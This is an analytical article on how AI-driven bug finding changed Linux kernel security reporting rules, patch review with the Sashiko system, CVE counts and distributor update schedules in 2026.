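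Kernel developers can choose only when a fix becomes visible, because the source code is public. Suppose they need four days to review a fix, and an embargo would hold it back for seven more. If the finder posts the patch publicly, attackers who read the mailing list can study it for four days before it goes into the kernel. If everyone keeps it private, attackers who already know about the bug have seven extra days in which no user has the fix. In both cases, users then take more time, often a lot, to install it. The better choice depends on how many attackers are in each group, which nobody knows.

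Whether a quick public fix is better than advance warning also depends on how users update. Bagnall mentioned engineers whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades of OpenStack, a system for running clouds, while their own workstations update curl automatically. A quick public fix is clearly better for the workstations, but someone who needs weeks to plan an upgrade benefits more from advance warning. The kernel runs on both sorts of machine, and Bagnall doubted that all projects should have the same process. Samba had kept its own more or less unchanged, even though a third of its valid bugs had duplicate reports.

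The duplicate reports are good evidence against a long embargo on an AI-found bug, but weaker evidence against an embargo of a few days for a serious bug that only one person has reported.

### Leaks or convergence

Kroah-Hartman explained the duplicates in the same discussion on 8 May, writing that modern LLMs all learn from their own earlier answers, "which makes the data totally public". If some did not, he added, outside companies were at least monitoring their output. He made a similar argument in a talk in August. *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026), a French summary of the talk, reports his view that once somebody finds a bug with a public LLM, the service shares the result with other users who ask similar questions, so people should treat everything they tell a hosted chatbot as public.

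A commenter under the summary offered a simpler explanation. Nearly everyone uses the same four or five models and asks them for the same kind of thing, and a language model tends to give an average answer. People would therefore find the same bugs even if no information passed between them.

The timing fits the commenter's explanation better. Stanley, who also worried that LLM companies train on their users' conversations, noted that one user's results could reach another only after some delay. A company has to collect the conversations, train a model on them and release it, which normally takes at least weeks. The kernel's duplicates arrived within days, and Kim's within hours. Leaks could explain those only if the services passed findings between customers almost immediately, and neither Kroah-Hartman nor Samuel's summary gives evidence that they do.

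Tarreau's experiment also supports convergence. A model running on his own computer receives nothing from other people's conversations, yet it found a bug that others had found. If it could search the web, it might have come across the published bug, but Tarreau presented the result as a real discovery. He had also said in March that the people sending duplicates were possibly using slightly different tools. Convergence can easily explain that, while a leak inside one company's service could only affect that service's users.

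Publicity probably also leads more people to the same bugs. When a vulnerability becomes known, many people ask their tools to look for similar ones in the same code. Claude did this kind of search in Ghostscript after reading about an earlier fix.

Kroah-Hartman's advice still makes sense, because a company that runs an LLM can usually read what its users type, and a person working on a secret fix has good reason not to show it to anyone else. Stanley suggested that developers should not use LLMs to write patches or announcements for bugs under embargo. But the cause of the duplicates matters for people who use local models. If leaks are the cause, someone who finds a bug with a local model can reasonably hope to be the only one who knows about it. Convergence seems more likely, though, and in that case the bug is hardly more secret than anyone else's. The kernel's rule applies to anyone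 who used AI to identify a bug, wherever the model was running.

### The May rules

Kroah-Hartman told the others on 8 May that after the past two months he would "violently agree" with Torvalds. He thought the developers should start sending ordinary bug descriptions, but not full reproducers, to the public lists, where their normal process worked well, especially if a fix came with the report. Willy Tarreau drafted a paragraph for him the same day, telling anyone who had used AI to identify a bug to "treat it as public", on the grounds that several researchers systematically found such bugs at the same time, often on the same day.

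"Systematically" was too strong for Tarreau's own figures, in which most reports had no duplicate. The paragraph still went into the rules when Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted Tarreau's patches on 12 May. Torvalds announced the change along with his complaint on 17 May, eleven days after he had suggested the change.

Under the May rules, anyone who found a bug with AI had to report it on a public mailing list and to the maintainers of the code. The report had to be short and in plain text, with the important facts first. The finder also had to have a tested reproducer, but could say in public only that it existed, and would send it privately if a maintainer asked.

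Tarreau also told finders to have their tool propose a fix and to test it before reporting the bug. He thought many AI tools were better at writing code than at evaluating it. If nobody could test the fix because it needed rare hardware or an almost unused network protocol, the bug was probably not a security bug. According to Samuel, Kroah-Hartman said in August that the developers filtered out false positives by asking for a fix with each report. This filter can't be very reliable, since an LLM will readily write a fix for a bug that doesn't exist, but a finder who has to test that fix may notice that it changes nothing.

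The same patches also reduced the security team's workload. Until then, reporters were supposed to copy the team on every report. Now they needed to do so only for their first few reports, when a message had no more than two recipients, or when they wanted help, for instance because nobody had answered within a week.

The rules made a finder read several sections to learn whether a bug was public or private, and Tarreau said on the day Corbet accepted the patches that he already wanted to rewrite that part. He also called the reproducer a "gray zone", because an AI tool could usually write one and the maintainers usually needed it, but the finder had to send it in a second, private message.

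Peisach had asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a program contains a finite number of bugs. Tarreau answered that the developers regularly updated the guide as circumstances changed. He had also noticed that AI tools read the guide and mostly followed it, unlike many people. By September the Linux kernel documentation included a list of steps for AI assistants. The assistant had to put a temporary note at the top of each report listing where to send each part. The patch had to go to the maintainers and the public list, but the report and the reproducer only to the maintainers. The developers had thus begun separating the public fix from the private details before they rewrote the guide.

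### The November rules

Torvalds merged the rewrite on 29 November 2026, just before he released the test version Linux 7.4-rc5, according to Goodtech's *Linux 7.4*. The rewrite consisted of 14 patches by Tarreau. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the largest patch only put existing paragraphs in a better order, after six months of small edits had left the guide inconsistent. Tarreau also removed the security list's address from two other documents because he suspected that people had been finding it there and writing to the list without seeing the guide.

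Anyone who finds a bug with AI now posts the fix publicly, with a description that leaves out how to exploit the bug. They send the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers, with a reference to the public patch so that the maintainers can match the two.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Test it and propose it with the report | Test it and post it publicly, without exploit details |
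| Full report | Public list and maintainers | Maintainers only |
| Reproducer | Keep it until a maintainer asks | Send it to the maintainers with the report |
| New reporters | Copy the security team on the first few reports | Send one report and wait for approval before sending more |

The public now gets less information about a bug than it did under the May rules. In May, an attacker reading the list could have found a description of the bug and its impact, while in November the attacker sees a code change and a neutral explanation of it. The maintainers get more information, because they receive the reproducer without having to ask for it. This answers part of Peisach's objection and removes the gray zone that had bothered Tarreau.

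It doesn't answer Bagnall's point, since an LLM can still help someone work backwards from the patch. The guide says that keeping an AI-found bug private "would protect nobody" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*), but nobody in the discussion had shown that. The guide also gives a practical reason for posting the fix, which holds even if no attacker knows about the bug. Several groups of developers automatically test the patches posted to their lists and wait for the results before merging them, and the AI review system Sashiko also reviews the patches. A patch sent privately misses all of this, and the maintainers have to post it on the list later anyway.

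The private list remains for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users. People who aren't sure whether a bug qualifies should report it privately, because the security team would rather look at a doubtful report than miss a real vulnerability. The exception for AI depends on people's honesty, since somebody who wants an embargo can claim to have found the bug by hand, and the team would have trouble proving otherwise. The guide promises never to blame anyone for following the public procedure. Honest reporters may need that reassurance, because many security researchers would normally consider it irresponsible to publish a fix before users can install it.

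People who report bugs now have seven days to answer questions, the same as the limit on embargoes. After that, the developers will most likely drop the report.

### One report under the current rules

In a hypothetical case, a student who has never written to the kernel developers asks an agent to look for bugs in the networking code. The agent finds a function that copies an address from a request without checking the address's length. An ordinary user of the machine can make a request that overwrites the memory next to the copied address and crashes the system.

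The agent reads the reporting guide and the threat model. An ordinary user should not be able to crash the machine, so this is a security bug. The student would report it privately if she had found it by reading the code herself, but she used AI, so she has to treat it as public.

She checks that the bug is still there in the latest development version and writes down the exact commit ID, which identifies one state of the source code, because "latest mainline" could mean a different version by the time somebody reads her email. The agent writes a 40-line reproducer, and she runs it in a virtual machine, which crashes. The agent then adds a length check. With the check in place, the reproducer no longer crashes the machine, and requests with a valid address still work. She also tries an address of exactly the maximum length, in case the check is off by one. She then looks up the commit that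 introduced the mistake and names it in a line that starts with "Fixes:", so that maintainers of older kernels can tell whether they need the patch.

A script gives her the names of two maintainers. On Monday she emails the patch to them and to the public networking list. She writes in the description that the function did not check the length of the address and now does. She doesn't mention a crash or explain how to build the request. She leaves the security team off the email because nobody should copy the team on messages to public lists.

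She sends her other email only to the two maintainers and copies the security team, because this is her first report and there are only two recipients. She writes in plain text, gives the commit ID, explains the problem, says that any user can trigger it with the default settings, and includes the reproducer's source code. If the reproducer were too long for the email, she could attach it as plain-text source files, but not as an archive or a compiled program. She also links to her public patch.

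The agent has found two more bugs in the meantime. She has to keep those to herself until somebody confirms that her first report is good. If the agent has misunderstood what the developers want, they will have to deal with one bad report from her instead of three.

On Wednesday a maintainer asks whether the bug also affects an older kernel. The reporter has a week to answer and needs to understand the code well enough to do so. If nobody had replied by the following Monday, she could have sent the report again, marked as a resend, without attachments and with the security team copied.

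On Thursday a researcher in another country finds the same missing check with a different tool. Before reporting it, he searches the networking list, finds the student's patch, and tests it with his own reproducer. He replies on the list that the patch works, but doesn't post the reproducer. Under the old rules he would have privately reported a bug that the security team already knew about. An attacker who found the bug that Thursday could read the same patch, but would have less time to exploit the bug before the fix went out.

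## Reviewing and fixing code with AI

Once the student's patch is on a public mailing list, an LLM may well be the first to comment on it. In March 2026, the month of Kroah-Hartman's interview, Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko, a system that reviews proposed kernel changes before maintainers accept them. According to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*, the project belongs to the foundation, and Google pays for the computing it needs to review everything developers send to the main kernel mailing list.

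### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Sashiko downloads each patch from the mailing list and applies it to a copy of the kernel's source code. An LLM then examines the patch in eleven stages, each described in the project's README (the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*). The LLM can also look up the surrounding code and earlier changes. Chris Mason, a longtime kernel developer, wrote the first version of many of its instructions.

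In the first seven stages, the LLM looks for different kinds of problems. It works out what the patch should achieve and whether the design makes sense, then checks whether the code matches its description. It traces how the code would run and checks how it reserves and releases memory. It also checks locks, which stop two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at once. It then looks for security holes and reads driver code the way a hardware engineer would.

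In the last four stages, the LLM merges its duplicate findings, compares the concerns it raised with those it dismissed, and keeps only the ones the code supports. It checks these again, estimates how serious they are, and writes a polite email with comments beside the relevant lines.

In the flawed fix invented earlier, a driver rejects names longer than 64 characters but still writes one byte too far when a name has exactly 64. The LLM should notice this while following the code, since it looks for off-by-one errors at that stage, and again during the security audit. It then merges the two findings. If it had also dismissed the problem at another stage because it assumed no device has such a long name, it would have to look for code that enforces a shorter limit. There is none, so the developer gets the comment and tightens the check by one.

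All of this work involves only reading the code. A developer who posts as asb told irogers, who had helped the Sashiko team, that a really helpful reviewer would build the code with and without the patch and write an input that triggered the bug. Irogers agreed that LLMs could do this, but at the time Sashiko gave its model only a few tools, so it lacked the kind of test that removes most false bug reports. Asb also found that a review used more tokens than he had expected, which would matter if Google stopped paying.

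### Caught bugs and false alarms

Sashiko's developers took the latest 1,000 kernel fixes that named the commit responsible for the bug, without filtering them, and checked whether Sashiko could find those bugs. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of them, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

The test contains only bugs that human reviewers missed, so they would have scored zero however good they were, and it is unfair for the README to call Sashiko "in some sense" better than them. Suppose reviewers had caught 3,000 other bugs before the code went in. They would have caught three-quarters of the total, and nobody knows how many of those 3,000 Sashiko would have found. The test does measure how much Sashiko can add to human review, which is what maintainers need to know, and finding half of the bugs people miss adds a lot.

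But the test includes only faulty changes, so it gives no idea of how often Sashiko complains about good ones. Suppose developers send 1,000 new patches, and 100 of them contain a bug that human reviewers would miss. Sashiko catches 54 of those. The share of its alarms that are true then depends entirely on the other 900 patches:

| Good patches that get a false alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
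|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 54 | 14 | 79% |
| 10% | 54 | 90 | 38% |
| 30% | 54 | 270 | 17% |

Sashiko catches the same share of bugs in every row. A program that flagged every patch would catch all 100 bugs, and 90% of its alarms would be false.

The README puts the false positive rate "well within 20% range", based on "limited manual reviews", and adds that most of the false positives are debatable. The developers probably mean that fewer than 20% of Sashiko's comments are wrong, which would match the top row. If they mean that up to 20% of good patches get a false alarm, there could be 180 false alarms for every 54 true ones. The README doesn't state how many comments they checked or who judged them.

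A false alarm can do more harm than wasting time. In April, an LWN commenter called iabervon pointed out that a developer might believe a wrong comment and add a bug while trying to address it. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, replied that this seemed overblown. In his experience, Sashiko had not yet been wrong when it firmly identified something as a bug. Its less certain comments were worse, though they often pointed to code that was hard to read. If most users have the same experience, developers can safely give more weight to the firm comments.

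Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory management code, liked Sashiko enough to want to make it mandatory there. The rate of false alarms would then matter more, because developers could no longer ignore a comment they thought was wrong.

Most of what developers have reported about AI review since March is opinion or anecdote. One of the more useful accounts comes from the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski, who said in August that he and his colleagues were using several of the strongest commercial models to help review patches. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (unclestephen, 2026), an article on a Russian Linux site, reports that Meta paid for this and that the models filtered out some hallucinations before people looked at the patches. Kicinski still said the maintainers were "completely overwhelmed" and warned that "the LLMs can only do so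 much." The models presumably helped, but they had not reduced the work to what his team could handle.

### The Assisted-by tag

Sashiko's comments leave a person to decide what goes into the kernel, and so do the kernel's rules for AI-written code. The rules shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. Every patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that the sender has the legal right to contribute the code, and an AI agent must not add that line. The human sender has to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, and take full responsibility for it. The kernel documentation also forbids the AI assistant to send anything itself.

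The same document requires a fix when someone uses an AI assistant to find bugs. The stated reason is that, "except in a few very rare cases", an assistant that can find a bug can also fix it. This is hard to reconcile with Kroah-Hartman's one-prompt experiment, in which the LLM found real problems but got about a third of the patches wrong. The procedure partly allows for wrong patches by requiring the assistant to test its fix, and to discard it and try another if it doesn't work.

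The rules also asked developers to mark AI help with a second line, "Assisted-by". At first, the line had to name the tool and the exact version of the model. In July, Christian Brauner, the filesystem maintainer, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because the longer version gave AI companies free advertising and provided "little or no useful information". Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, asked other developers whether there was a consensus on Brauner's change. At least one maintainer had been deleting the tags before accepting patches, and Corbet hoped the shorter form might persuade him to stop. One version of the documentation has the shorter form, but the version on the Linux kernel project's website, which has the same procedure for fixing bugs, doesn't mention the tag, so the developers seem to have dropped it.

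Brauner is right that the model's name hardly helps someone review a particular patch, but it would have helped to measure the tools. With the names recorded, anyone could count how often later developers had to repair patches from each model version, and see whether Kroah-Hartman's error rate of a quarter to a third was falling. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording how the sender used the LLM instead, for example for design, code or tests. That would at least distinguish patches an LLM wrote from those it only helped to test.

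The tags can't show how much AI contributes. LWN's statistics for Linux 7.0 listed 31 commits with an Assisted-by line, when an average release in 2025 contained about 13,000 changes. Another 105 were among the more than 12,000 waiting for the next release, or less than 1%. LWN added that many contributors were clearly leaving the tag out. In September, after Torvalds jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test version, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the tag could settle the question, but nobody had published a count. A count would only be a minimum, since tagging depends on people's honesty. It would also miss patches written by hand for bugs that AI tools reported.

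### What the CVE totals count

On 28 August 2026 Kroah-Hartman posted a chart of CVEs per kernel release to preview his September talk at Kernel Recipes, a developers' conference in Paris. In reply to a question, he said the chart counted the CVEs fixed in each release, not the ones added. Each release from 6.9 to 6.19 had about 500. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reported that the number passed 1,000 with 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2.

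The 2003 file server bug that Carlini reported appears in the chart only once, in the release that fixed it. This makes that release look worse, even though the fix made the kernel safer. If nobody looked for bugs during a release, its count would be zero.

More changes of every kind were also going into the kernel, but that can explain only part of the rise. Version 7.3 was the first release with more than 20,000 commits, so 7.2 had at most 20,000, a little over 50% more than the 2025 average, while the number of CVEs had tripled.

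The chart is hard to reconcile with the 2025 rate of about 100 new CVEs a week, which would make 800 to 900 per release. Many of those CVE numbers probably went to fixes in older releases, because the kernel project only began tracking CVEs properly in 2024. The last bar on the chart may also be too short, because version 7.2 was about two weeks old when Kroah-Hartman posted the chart, and the team often assigns numbers later than that.

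The kernel's broad definition of a vulnerability makes all the totals larger. In a 2024 talk, summarised in Kernel Recipes' *live blog day 1 afternoon* (2024), Kroah-Hartman said he had firmly opposed CVEs five years earlier and had been wrong. The kernel project now assigns its own CVEs, on condition that it documents every vulnerability. It counts even a bug that lets someone trigger one of the kernel's internal warnings as a vulnerability. Such a warning is harmless on most machines, but an attacker can use the bug to crash a machine that an administrator has set to stop at the first warning. In his August slides, Kroah-Hartman advises people to turn that setting off.

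This policy was in force for the whole period on the chart, so it can't by itself explain why the count tripled. It could still exaggerate the rise, because LLMs are good at finding small mistakes in code that few people use, and many of those would never get a number under a narrower policy.

A triage of a batch of kernel CVEs from July, published by Openwall (2026), gives some idea of how many are serious. It recommended that administrators treat a fix as urgent only if their systems matched one of a short list of descriptions. One flaw let an attacker on the same local network run code on a machine, but only if the machine used a particular Intel network card in a particular mode. The rest of the batch was less severe, had nothing to do with security, or affected only narrow configurations. The total number of CVEs is therefore a poor measure of the danger to someone running a server,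 though it's a better measure of work, since a developer had to write and review a fix for each one.

Daniel Stenberg, who wanted the numbers for a talk, coloured the rise red. Kroah-Hartman told him that red should be "good", since the developers were "fixing lots of old debt". He said they weren't adding more buggy code, and cited figures for the releases in which the bugs first appeared, among which version 5.15, from 2021, stands out.

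Such figures will always make recent code look better than it is, because people have had five years to find the bugs in 5.15 and only a few months to find those in 7.2. To compare releases more fairly, Kroah-Hartman would have to count the bugs people found in each one within, say, six months of its appearance. Even that would be unfair to the newest releases, because more people now search with better tools.

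Developers have also eliminated some bugs by deleting old code. TechSpot reports that they removed the subsystem for ISDN, an old kind of digital telephone line, along with old drivers that had dozens of CVEs. During work on Linux 7.3, they dropped support for a 1990s Unix file system whose maintainer thought the code had become little more than a target for automated bug checkers. Deleting code also removes undiscovered bugs and leaves no fixes to review.

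Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* and TechSpot both expected the vulnerability total for Linux 7.3 to pass 2,000, based on extending the line on Kroah-Hartman's chart. At the time, 7.3 was still more than a month from release.

### The patches behind the totals

Linux 7.3 came out on 18 October with a record 18,765 changes, excluding merge commits, from a record 3,021 developers (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*). More than a quarter of the developers, 807, were contributing for the first time. It is unclear whether LLMs explain that too. When LWN noticed a similar increase in 7.0, it warned that there could be any number of explanations.

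For the 7.3 kernel, Kicinski and a colleague handled 632 networking fixes and 648 patches for future development. He thought a third to a half of the 648, or about 215 to 325, were low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications that came from AI. Few of these would appear in a count of CVEs. Each may improve the code slightly, but together they take up the time of people who also have to review urgent fixes.

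Torvalds changed his explanation for oversized test versions of the kernel several times over the year. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reported that in August he blamed reviews by AI tools and called the larger sizes a "new normal". In September he wrote that the size of one test version might be random, and that everyone would blame AI anyway because it was easy to blame.

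By November, Torvalds was more certain of AI's effect on kernel development. He accepts new work during a merge window, normally two weeks at the start of each development cycle. The window for 7.4 brought in 19,671 commits, 21% more than the previous record, set by 7.3. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, reports that Torvalds attributed this to AI tools, including patches that the tools suggested and people often rewrote. He preferred to get this work during the merge window, before the weeks set aside for testing, and hoped AI fixes were becoming an ordinary part of development. He also thought some developers had hurried to get their work into 7.4 because they expected it to receive long-term support.

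On 8 November, Torvalds wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* (Torvalds, 2026) that AI fixes had again driven much of the work, and that he would probably stop repeating this because people could take it for granted. He added that Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains bpf, the part of the kernel that lets users load small programs into it, had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought this "sounds lovely if true". He didn't believe most other areas had got that far, but he thought the trend might be starting to reverse.

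Starovoitov had 40 commits of his own in that week's version, 12 of them to bpf's tests. His claim means that the number of open bug reports is falling, which could be because people are reporting fewer bugs or because developers are fixing more. If the drop is mainly due to his own effort, it may not last, and it won't happen in parts of the kernel with less energetic maintainers.

### Ubuntu's two-week updates

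A kernel fix helps users only once they install it, and most of them get their kernel from a distributor. In September Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, announced that it would update its kernels every two weeks. It blamed both automated bug finding and the kernel project's habit of giving CVEs to almost any bug, in an explanation quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

The change is smaller than it sounds because Canonical's previous four-week cycles already included two-week security cycles for critical and high-severity flaws, according to Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026). Fixes for less serious flaws gain the most, since one that is ready at a random moment now waits one week on average for the next update instead of two. At the pace of Linux 7.2, developers fix about 350 CVEs in every two-week cycle, though any one machine uses only a small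 part of the code they affect.

Canonical also aims to offer a safe workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public, or to say that there is none. It did something similar in the spring for Copy Fail, a flaw that let ordinary users take control of a machine. Ubuntu's developers started the next security cycle early and meanwhile released an update that disabled the faulty module.

For the worst flaws, the workaround probably matters more than the shorter cycle. Kroah-Hartman's slides put the average time before attackers exploit a vulnerability at 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026. The negative number presumably means that attacks begin a week before a fix is available. He doesn't cite a source. The averages can only include vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, which are a small minority, but for those even a two-week wait is too long.

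### Will it take 18 months?

Kroah-Hartman ended his June slides by predicting a "rocky 18 months", and in August he predicted a "rough 18 months". Counted from June, that period would end around December 2027; counted from August, around February 2028. He didn't show how he arrived at 18 months, and the slides don't make clear what should have improved by then. He may have been thinking of companies with systems to protect as much as of maintainers.

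If developers are clearing an old backlog, as Tarreau hoped in March, the reports must eventually slow down. How long that takes depends on the size of the backlog, which nobody knows.

Two invented cases show how much it matters. In both, each release adds 400 new bugs and developers fix 1,500 in the first release. One case starts with 10,000 bugs, and the tools find 15% of those present during each release. The other starts with 30,000, and the tools find 5%.

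| Release | Bugs fixed, starting from 10,000 | Bugs fixed, starting from 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Second | 1,335 | 1,445 |
| Fifth | about 970 | about 1,300 |
| Tenth | about 650 | about 1,100 |

By the tenth release, about 18 months after the first, the work has fallen by more than half with the smaller backlog, and Kroah-Hartman looks right, but it has fallen by about a quarter with the larger one. The two cases differ by only 110 bugs in the second release, so a single good release would be little evidence of which one was true.

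Neither case matches what has happened so far, because the real numbers were still rising when Kroah-Hartman drew his chart. The backlog argument could still be right, since more people were searching with better tools, and that can keep the numbers rising for a while even as the backlog shrinks. But a stronger model also finds bugs that earlier ones could not. If that happens every few months, the backlog that matters to maintainers keeps refilling even if nobody writes new bugs.

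In his August slides, Kroah-Hartman compares the situation to the year 2000 problem and to the arrival of fuzzers and automated code analysis tools. The year 2000 problem had a fixed date, after which most of the work was over, but fuzzers have been finding kernel bugs for many years. irogers believed that syzkaller, the best-known kernel fuzzer, still had thousands of open issues. That backlog didn't disappear after 18 months, and developers learned to live with it, partly because nobody expected them to answer automated emails from a fuzzer.

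In the long run, the amount of work depends on how many new bugs go in. In both invented cases, fixes eventually settle at 400 per release, the same as the number of new bugs. If Sashiko stopped 53.6% of those bugs and its comments caused no new ones, fixes would settle at about 186, so rgmoore was right to make the backlog argument depend on checking new code as strictly as old code. If a quarter or more of AI-written patches are wrong, as Kroah-Hartman estimates, and reviewers let some of the bad ones through, the effort to clear the backlog will also add to it. His security team has found money for a full-time developer to help with the reports, but one person can't do much about the quality of 20,000 commits.

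The CVE total for each release is the simplest figure to watch. If the backlog is shrinking, the total should peak and then fall for several releases in a row, even if developers define vulnerabilities at least as broadly as before and people search at least as hard. If it is still above 1,500 at the end of 2027, the 18-month forecast was wrong, at least for the kernel's developers.

Developers could check whether new code is improving by comparing how many bugs per thousand changes people find within six months of a release, before and after Sashiko began its reviews. A falling rate would be strong evidence of improvement, because better searching should raise the rate. They could do the same for patches with an Assisted-by line, if enough people still added one.

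Duplicate reports could give a rough estimate of the backlog. If two teams search independently and find 100 bugs each, with 20 on both lists, each has found about a fifth of the total, so there are around 500. If they share 80 bugs, the total is only about 125. This method would underestimate the total because LLMs tend to find the same easy bugs, and it would leave out bugs that current tools can't find. But if the same two teams repeated the exercise every few months with the same tools, a growing overlap would suggest that those tools were running out of bugs to find.

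Bpf, Starovoitov's part of the kernel, should provide the earliest evidence. If he is right about it and the cause is a shrinking backlog, new reports there should keep falling over the next few releases, and the number of fixes should then fall too. If reports rise again when stronger models come out, the bpf developers will have cleared only the bugs that 2026's tools could find.
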